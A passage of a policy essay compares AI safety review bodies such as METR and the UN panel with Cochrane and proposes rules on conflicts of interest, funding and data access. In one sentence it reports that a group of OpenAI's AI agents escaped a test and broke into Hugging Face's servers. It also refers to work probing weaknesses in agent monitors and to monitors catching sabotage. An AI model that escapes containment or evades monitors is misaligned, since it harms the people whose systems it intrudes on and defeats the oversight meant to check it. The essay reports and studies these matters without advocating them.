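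The panel has a broader political base than Bengio's report, but that also exposes it to politics. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel from the UN's existing resources, which is a weak basis for a body that must report every year.

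Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't bar people who work for AI companies. Cochrane bars drug company staff from being authors of its reviews. A company scientist on a panel of 40 has less influence than one of three authors of a review, but could still shape the chapter on their own subject.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a smaller project, run by MIT FutureTech, a university research group. Peter Slattery and colleagues launched it in August 2024 with 777 risks taken from 43 existing classifications, and have added more since. Anyone can read the database for free and suggest documents to include, but the MIT team decides what goes in.

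The repository uses published documents, so it doesn't depend on developers for access. It also has the most in common with a systematic review, since the team searched the literature systematically. But it records which risks people have described, and doesn't assess how likely each risk is or whether a safeguard against it works. A comparable medical database would list every side effect anyone had suggested for a drug, but not how many patients had each one.

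### METR and its donors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is based in Berkeley, California. It split off from another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023. Its own tests make it more like a team that runs clinical trials than like a Cochrane Review Group. It also reviews other people's evidence: METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

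METR's most ambitious work so far is the Frontier Risk Report, which covers several companies. For that report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some unpublished information, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Donations pay for nearly all of this. METR names the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. The institute also houses the secretariat of Bengio's report, so a cut to its budget could hurt both METR and the report.

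METR is well funded at present. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This is roughly five times the Cochrane charity's income for 2024, though donors may pay the commitments over several years.

METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It seems to have been less strict before. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in an online post that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. Refusing all such donations is simpler and means METR does not have to judge how senior a donor is.

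AI companies don't pay METR for its assessments, but they give it access to models and free tokens, the units they charge by for using a model. This resembles a drug company supplying its product free to an independent trial. Cochrane lets researchers from such a trial lead a review if they kept complete control of the study, but METR doesn't always have complete control over what it publishes.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside from an audit.

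The ties are a weakness that a ban on donations can't remove, but they haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026 METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to how much the company had inferred from a small survey of its own staff.

The argument about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and explains that they should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to look inside Anthropic. Companies have also promised the White House that they will work with outside evaluators, but they can choose which ones.

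### The four bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | MIT AI Risk Repository | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding:** who pays | UK government commissions it | UN, from existing resources | A university research group | Donors, with free tokens from companies |
| For how long | No treaty guarantees it | Members have three-year terms, but no separate budget | As long as the group can support it | Commitments of $71 million raised in six months of 2026 |
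| **Authorship:** who picks the authors | UK chose the chair, who leads the experts | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | The MIT team | METR hires its own staff |
| Role of developers' staff | Can comment on drafts | Can be members if they disclose it | Can suggest documents | Give interviews and data |
| **Editing:** who can change the text | The experts | The panel | The MIT team | METR, but a company may have the right to redact |
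| **Access:** data it can demand | None | None | None | None, but companies share some by agreement |
| Updates | About yearly, with two shorter updates in 2025 | Yearly | Irregular | New assessments several times a year |

All four can write their own conclusions, but none can make a developer hand over anything. METR sees far more than the others because companies give it access, and in return it has to accept their conditions.

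### What Anthropic redacted

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. It provided six METR employees with company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One of their projects was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time from August 12 to October 29, or roughly half a year of one person's time. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

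METR published its findings on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. At the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

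Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down. A reader who doubts that the acceleration will last would want to check that analysis.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Three weeks earlier, it had described its general approach, which is to let evaluators see safety-relevant information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and publish their conclusions. Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from the Associated Press when the assessment came out, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

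Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than the ones drug companies gave for withholding trial data, because a description of how to speed up AI research might help a careless competitor build a dangerous system sooner. Releasing the Tamiflu records could not have made influenza more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

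METR could have refused these terms, as Tom Jefferson refused Roche's. But Roche had wanted to keep even the confidentiality agreement secret, whereas METR could tell readers that most of the key evidence was missing. METR also learned things that an outsider could not have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

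The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic's public statement compared the figure with a threshold, and readers could not see how close the two were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have had a much weaker basis for saying so without the private version.

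Still, a reader has to trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can keep a company's accounts private because accountants agree on how to check them, but researchers don't yet agree on how to check an AI system, so they need to see each other's evidence.

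Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Unlike METR, Congress can legally compel disclosure, but its members would need experts to interpret what they received.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

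The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but had given no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in that summer, after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

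OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called the violations a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts don't fully contradict each other. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR something the company's rules forbid, and a company has to be able to enforce such rules. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so no outsider can judge whether the breach was serious or whether dismissal was a fair penalty. Cochrane's members had the same problem when the board kept its lawyer's findings about Peter Gøtzsche confidential.

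The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made its staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. The fear is reasonable, though there is no direct evidence for it yet. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews, and an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator may well answer more cautiously. The evaluator couldn't list what that employee left out in a table of redactions, because it wouldn't know about it.

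METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dispute. On October 22 it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new ones.

### The work that none of them does

Suppose a government wants to know whether reading an AI agent's written reasoning catches more attempts at sabotage than watching only its actions. Bengio's report or the UN panel might give the question a few paragraphs, the MIT database would list sabotage as a risk, and METR might test one company's system. None of them would produce the kind of answer Cochrane gives about corticosteroids.

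Such an answer starts from a protocol, and none of the four regularly publishes protocols for narrow questions about whether a safeguard works. It must also include experiments with disappointing results, but none of the four keeps a register of AI safety experiments. If a developer tests a safeguard ten times and publishes only the two best results, outsiders may never learn about the other eight.

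Reviewers would often be unable to pool the results, because developers test different models in different ways. Ratings of certainty, like the GRADE ratings Cochrane uses, would still help an official who can't judge the experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe uncertainty in words, and METR does the same for its own estimates, but nobody applies one scale across the field.

The four bodies also lack an editor who is separate from the authors and can refuse to publish a review. They have no common rule on how many authors may have taken money from a developer, and no shared system for readers to publish objections and get the authors to answer them. Keiji Hayashi used such a system to question the evidence on Tamiflu. A reader who finds a similar mistake in an AI safety report can write to its authors or post about it online, but nobody has to reply.

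## Which of Cochrane's practices an AI safety review body could use

Most proposals for a body to review AI safety evidence are modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, rather than on Cochrane. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, written before the Bletchley summit of 2023, called for a hub that would gather other people's research and do none of its own. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) added principles including stable funding, freedom from commercial bias and protection for companies' intellectual property. One of its seven authors was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and AI developers have an obvious interest in having their intellectual property protected.

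*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single body could do everything. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives them political weight, but the whole process takes five to seven years. The paper recommended a broad UN report and a separate annual report on advanced AI, led mainly by independent scientists.

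A body modelled on Cochrane could be smaller than either. It would answer narrow questions about whether a safeguard works, and the big reports could use its answers, as the World Health Organization uses Cochrane's. The proposals leave open most of the working rules for such a body. Cochrane's experience suggests some, but they are untested in AI safety.

### A team of nine authors

Suppose nine people offer to review whether reading an AI agent's written reasoning catches more sabotage than watching only its actions. Under Cochrane's two-thirds rule, at least six must be free of financial conflicts, including the first and last authors. The table applies the 2020 policy by Macbeth and colleagues to an invented team and treats frontier developers as the companies with a stake in the result.

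| Author | Tie to a developer | Status under Cochrane's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | None | Clear |
| Government evaluator | None | Clear |
| Lecturer | Her university gets money that she can't control | Clear, but must declare it |
| Nonprofit researcher | Free model access for an experiment he fully controlled | Clear, but can't judge that experiment |
| Doctoral student | Grant from a foundation that owns part of a developer | Clear |
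| Second professor | Controls a research grant from a developer | Conflicted |
| Consultant | Fees for advice last year | Conflicted |
| Former employee | Left four years ago but kept some shares | Conflicted |
| Current employee | Salary | Barred |

The current employee has to leave the team. If someone with no ties replaces them, six authors are free of conflicts under the rule and the team passes. But three of those six have some connection to a developer's money or models. If the rule counted these connections too, only three authors would be free of conflicts and the team would fail.

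Salaries are the easiest financial tie to deal with. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would bar current employees of companies or governments from the panel's main expert committee, but admit former employees without a waiting period. Cochrane's three-year wait is safer, because someone who left a developer last month may hope to go back.

Cochrane's wording on shares is too unclear to copy. The policy bars anyone who owns any part of a company with a stake in the review, yet it lists shares among the conflicts that up to a third of the review team may have. An early employee's shares in an AI developer can be worth far more than any speaking fee, so an AI safety body should bar people who directly hold shares in a developer. It should apply the same rule to a spouse's shares, because Cochrane's policy defines personal relationships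 but has no rule about them for authors.

Grants are harder to judge because developers' money can pass through other organisations. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution to The Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Under Cochrane's lenient rule on charities, the fund's grants would not count. Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, probably would not count either, but they should, because the foundation gets richer when OpenAI does. A declaration may be enough for grants from a mixed fund if the developer has no say over who gets them.

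In judging conflicts of interest, the body should give more weight to who controlled a study's results than to whether the researchers had free access to a model. *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists what developers offered outside researchers. OpenAI gave them up to $1,000 of free credit, and the institute found no support from Meta or DeepSeek. Excluding everyone who had used such credit would remove many of the people who run experiments. If the developer could decide what the researchers published, the body should treat the study as having a conflict of interest.

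### Whether enough clear authors exist

Existing counts cover only some of these ties. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies produced 383 of them, or 33%. Dividing the credit by each institution's share of the authors gives the companies 255 papers and the universities 438. So academics write most of this work, seldom with company staff. But the sample leaves out every other institution, and a university author may have a company grant or a recent company job.

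*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. That figure covers all AI research and is now old.

A fuller count exists for research on social media, where academics also depend on companies for data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for ties between four technology companies and the researchers who wrote 295 prominent papers. It found ties for 21% of the researchers, but 49% of the papers had at least one author with a tie, and people who had written six or more of the papers almost always had ties.

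If a share $p$ of researchers have ties and someone picks nine at random, the chance that at least six are clear is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

The team passes nine times out of ten when $p$ is 21%, but only one time in four when $p$ is 50%. Authors aren't really picked at random, but the calculation shows how quickly the rule becomes hard to meet as ties become more common. If AI safety resembles social media research, junior authors without ties will be easy to find, and experienced first and last authors without ties will be much harder to find. The body could recruit statisticians, computer security researchers and people who already write systematic reviews in medicine. They would know less about the models than AI safety researchers do, but more about judging experiments.

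The body could not rely on authors' declarations of competing interests alone. Of 227 social media papers whose authors declared none, 42% had ties that should have been disclosed. Public records would help little. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers disagree on whether past funding, special access to data and collaboration count as competing interests. The declaration form should therefore ask about each of these by name, and someone should compare the answers with the author's CV.

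One objection to these rules is that they shut out developers' own staff, who understand the models best. Morse and colleagues would let up to three experts with industry ties join each working group of 15 to 20, and would have a council of companies comment on drafts. A review body could borrow the second idea by letting developers' staff comment on the protocol and the draft in public, under their own names, and requiring the review's authors to answer. The companies would contribute what they know without choosing the wording, and readers could see what they had asked for.

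### Paying people to write

Cochrane relies on unpaid authors, many of whom have university or hospital salaries. This would probably not work in AI safety, because developers can pay people with the right skills far more, and the field rewards new experiments more than careful summaries of old ones.

MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) similarly write in *An alignment journal coming soon* that the "uncompensated committee" model of refereeing is flawed, and they plan to pay referees at their new journal. The journal will not fill the gap that a review body would, because it will start with theoretical work and they have no plans yet to publish replications.

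A review body should also pay its authors, and pay them again for updates, which Cochrane's volunteers neglected most. But payment gives managers a power over authors that Cochrane's managers never had. To limit that power, the body could set the fee when it accepts the protocol and pay it when the review is finished, whether or not the editors publish it.

### A small budget without its largest payer

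The budget below is for the paid work of a body that publishes 12 reviews or major updates a year. Its prices are invented but plausible.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 20 editors, search specialists and other staff | $3.6 million |
| Nine authors per review, at $10,000 each | $1.08 million |
| Four referees per review, at $2,500 each | $0.12 million |
| Computing and model access, at normal prices | $0.6 million |
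| Legal work, security and checks on conflicts | $0.6 million |
| Total | $6 million |

Selling a product, as Cochrane sells its Library, would be a poor way to raise this money. AI developers would be among the most likely buyers and could become the largest. A paywall would also keep new findings from the public when they were most useful.

A government could easily afford $6 million, but Cochrane's loss of its UK grant shows the danger of relying on a single government. Governments also have interests of their own, such as attracting AI companies or staying ahead of a rival country. Philanthropists could afford it too, but most of their money for AI safety comes from one funder. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 list of grantmakers, puts philanthropic donations to AI safety in 2025 at roughly $554 million. About $400 million of that, or 72%, came from Coefficient Giving, called Open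 Philanthropy until late 2025. The list may count some of the money twice.

Suppose the body keeps $3 million in reserve, enough for six months of spending. The table shows how long the reserve would last if the largest payer left and the body did not cut its spending.

| Source of the $6 million | Largest payer | Income left without it | Reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | $6 million | Nothing | 6 months |
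| Donors in the same proportions as in 2025 | $4.3 million | $1.7 million | 8 months |
| Several payers, none above 25% | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | 24 months |

Two years is long enough to find another funder. With that much time, the body could also more easily publish a review that its largest funder dislikes, because it could survive losing the money.

Some organisations already limit themselves in this way. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. If a grantee's limit is half, each dollar from other funders lets it accept one from its main funder. A limit of 25% is much stricter, because the body must raise three dollars from others for each dollar it accepts from its largest funder. If the others gave $2.4 million, the largest could add at most $0.8 million,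 giving the body a total of $3.2 million.

Limiting the share of funding that can come from any one donor could leave a review body short of money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving explains that some good organisations are short of money because they want other donors, whose money is scarcer. A new body could start with a limit of 50% and commit in writing to reach 25% within three years.

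The limit should apply to the original source of the money, because grantmakers fund one another. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors, so several funders that appear separate could withdraw on the same advice.

The body should also not take money from developers or their current employees. The new journal's organisers thought the risk of bias from company support outweighed its benefits, but said they would consider personal donations from current or former employees. That may be acceptable for a journal of theory, but a body that judges the employers' safeguards should follow METR and refuse gifts from current employees.

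Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government's money pays for a particular finding. Pooling would also help a review body, but the body would still need the limit, because a large donor can threaten to leave the pool.

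### Editors who don't write

Separating editing from writing is one of the easiest Cochrane practices for a new body to adopt from the start. According to Pouget and colleagues, Britain gave the chair of the International AI Safety Report full control over its content. This protects the report from government interference, but it also means that the person who leads the writing decides when the report is good enough.

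In a small field, editors and authors will often know each other. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 34% of the academic editors who handled social media papers had company ties, and none of the published papers disclosed them. Of the papers handled by editors with such ties, 11% had an author who had recently published with the editor. A review body should give each manuscript to an editor who hasn't written with any of its authors in the past four years, and it should publish the editor's interests along with the authors'.

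Cochrane also bars company employees from its boards, and an AI safety review body should follow the same rule. The new journal has two Google DeepMind researchers on its advisory board, but that is reasonable for a journal that wants good advice on theory.

Another idea worth borrowing comes from MacKinlay and Riedel, who will have referees of an accepted paper write a short guide to what it contributes and where readers should be careful. A similar note beside each review would show officials what informed outsiders doubted. After the dispute over its mask review, Cochrane could not agree with the authors on new wording for the summary, but it would not have needed their agreement to publish a referee's note.

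Cochrane's Editor in Chief decides the most serious appeals, including those about conflicts of interest. An AI safety review body should instead send appeals to a few outsiders who serve fixed terms and whom the editor can't dismiss.

### Rules for a quarrel

Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, so a review body will have disputes. It should write rules for handling them before it knows who will be involved.

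The body's first rules should let a review author publish a dissent, with a word limit and a reply from the other authors. Tucker and colleagues say the UN panel smoothed over its members' disagreements and added only that "no member endorses every point". Bengio's 2024 interim report handled one disagreement better. Ireland's representative thought its tone too negative and published a brief dissent, so readers could see both views.

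Morse and colleagues suggest a council of 40 member states that could add footnotes to the UN panel's annual report, or change its text with a two-thirds majority, so 27 governments could overrule the scientists. Morse and colleagues accept this because governments are more likely to act on a report they have approved. An AI safety review body needs that approval less, so it should allow only footnotes.

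The body must also decide who speaks for it. Cochrane's policy on this was unclear, which made its trouble with Peter Gøtzsche worse. A simple rule could let members say anything in their own names, but count only published reviews and statements by the Editor in Chief as the body's position. The rule should explicitly cover newspaper articles, complaints to regulators, evidence in court and the use of letterhead, all of which caused trouble for Cochrane.

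An AI safety review body should have separate rules for removing people from each role, because someone can be a bad trustee and still a good author. Mediation should come first, and people outside the board should hear the case. Expelling a member should require votes equal to two-thirds of all board seats, including empty ones. Neither of Cochrane's votes to expel Gøtzsche would have met this threshold.

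### Agreeing on data in advance

The Tamiflu reviewers negotiated for records after they knew which ones they needed, when Roche already had a reason to resist. An AI safety body should negotiate earlier. It could offer every developer the same contract and publish it, with terms such as these:

- The developer supplies the results of all its tests of a safeguard, including the failures, by a fixed date.
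- Reviewers may see confidential material, but the developer can redact it from the review only for reasons listed in the contract.
- The review states what the developer redacted or refused to supply, and how much the conclusion depends on it.
- The developer can correct facts but can't delay publication.

Suleyman and colleagues argued that companies would share detailed information only with a body that protected their secrets. The second term is meant to provide that protection. Strauss and colleagues suggest different levels of access to data on how people use AI systems. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. Their proposal would also protect companies and researchers from some legal claims. A review team could qualify as an auditor, but its readers would have to trust its account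 of data they could not see.

Reviewers also need to know which experiments exist. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests requiring ethics approval for company studies, perhaps with registration, which would show how much research companies start and never publish. Trial registers do this in medicine. AI developers could likewise register their safety tests before running them.

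None of this forces a developer to sign. The body would put pressure on developers mainly through its rating of certainty, which it could lower whenever important data were missing. A developer with good results would then have a reason to share them. A developer whose safeguard had failed might accept a low rating rather than reveal the failure, and only a law would make it hand over the data.

### Months, while models change

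Cochrane reviews typically take two years. If a developer releases a model every four months, it will have released six more by the time a review that long is published.

Medicine has also struggled to keep reviews current. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they were published, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. One answer is the living review, which authors keep updating. But *Living systematic reviews ensure evidence stays current* reports that few researchers have adopted the format, and suggests hubs that would each serve one field. A comment reproduced in The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* proposes a network of living databases at different institutions, from which anyone could quickly produce a review. The comment also raises concerns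 about fake papers written by AI. Removing a bad study from a database would keep it out of every later review.

AI can speed up much of the work. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes AgentSLR, which produces a preliminary summary of the research on a disease in under 48 hours. People still have to check what such a system leaves out. Refereeing also takes time, though the new journal hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. With paid authors and a narrow question, a first version within six months seems achievable. Morse and colleagues also chose six months as the interval between updates from the UN panel's working groups.

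Faster work won't help if a review covers only a model that developers have already replaced. Reviewers should ask about a type of safeguard and record the model and date of every test. A trend across models may then be more useful than an average. If a monitor caught 90% of sabotage attempts by one model, 80% by its successor and 70% by the next, the average is 80%, but anyone planning for a fourth model should expect less than 70%.

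### When there is too little to pool

Many questions will not have three comparable tests. AI safety is a young field, though it is growing fast. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. Even with more papers, many results will be too different to pool.

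A systematic review can be worth doing without a meta-analysis. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) searched the peer-reviewed research by a set method and sorted it by the risks it addressed and the remedies it proposed. A review body could begin the same way and add ratings of how certain the evidence is.

A review body could also borrow the evidence gap map from Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration. This is a grid with treatments or policies down the side and outcomes across the top, and each cell shows what evidence exists. *Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety* suggests making them for AI because they are quicker to produce than full reviews. One reader replied that a map needs agreed outcomes, which AI safety doesn't have yet. The objection is fair for broad outcomes such as reducing catastrophic risk, but weaker for narrow ones such as the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor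 catches.

AI researchers can also often repeat their experiments more easily than doctors can. Nobody can rerun the corticosteroid trials with a better definition of illness. But Silva found that 94% of AI safety papers rely on automated measurements, and a team with access to the models can often repeat an automated test in days. If a map showed that five tests of one safeguard used five definitions of success, the body could pay to rerun all five with the same definition and then pool the results. A team that didn't rerun the tests should do the review, since authors aren't allowed to judge their own experiments.

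Automated tests mostly measure what a model does, which may differ from the harm people suffer. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva's sample mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk subjects such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion. Cochrane mostly let its authors choose the topics they were keen to review. If an AI safety body did the same, it would review what researchers and developers already like to study. It should therefore let the public and officials propose questions, and it should publish its reasons for choosing among them.
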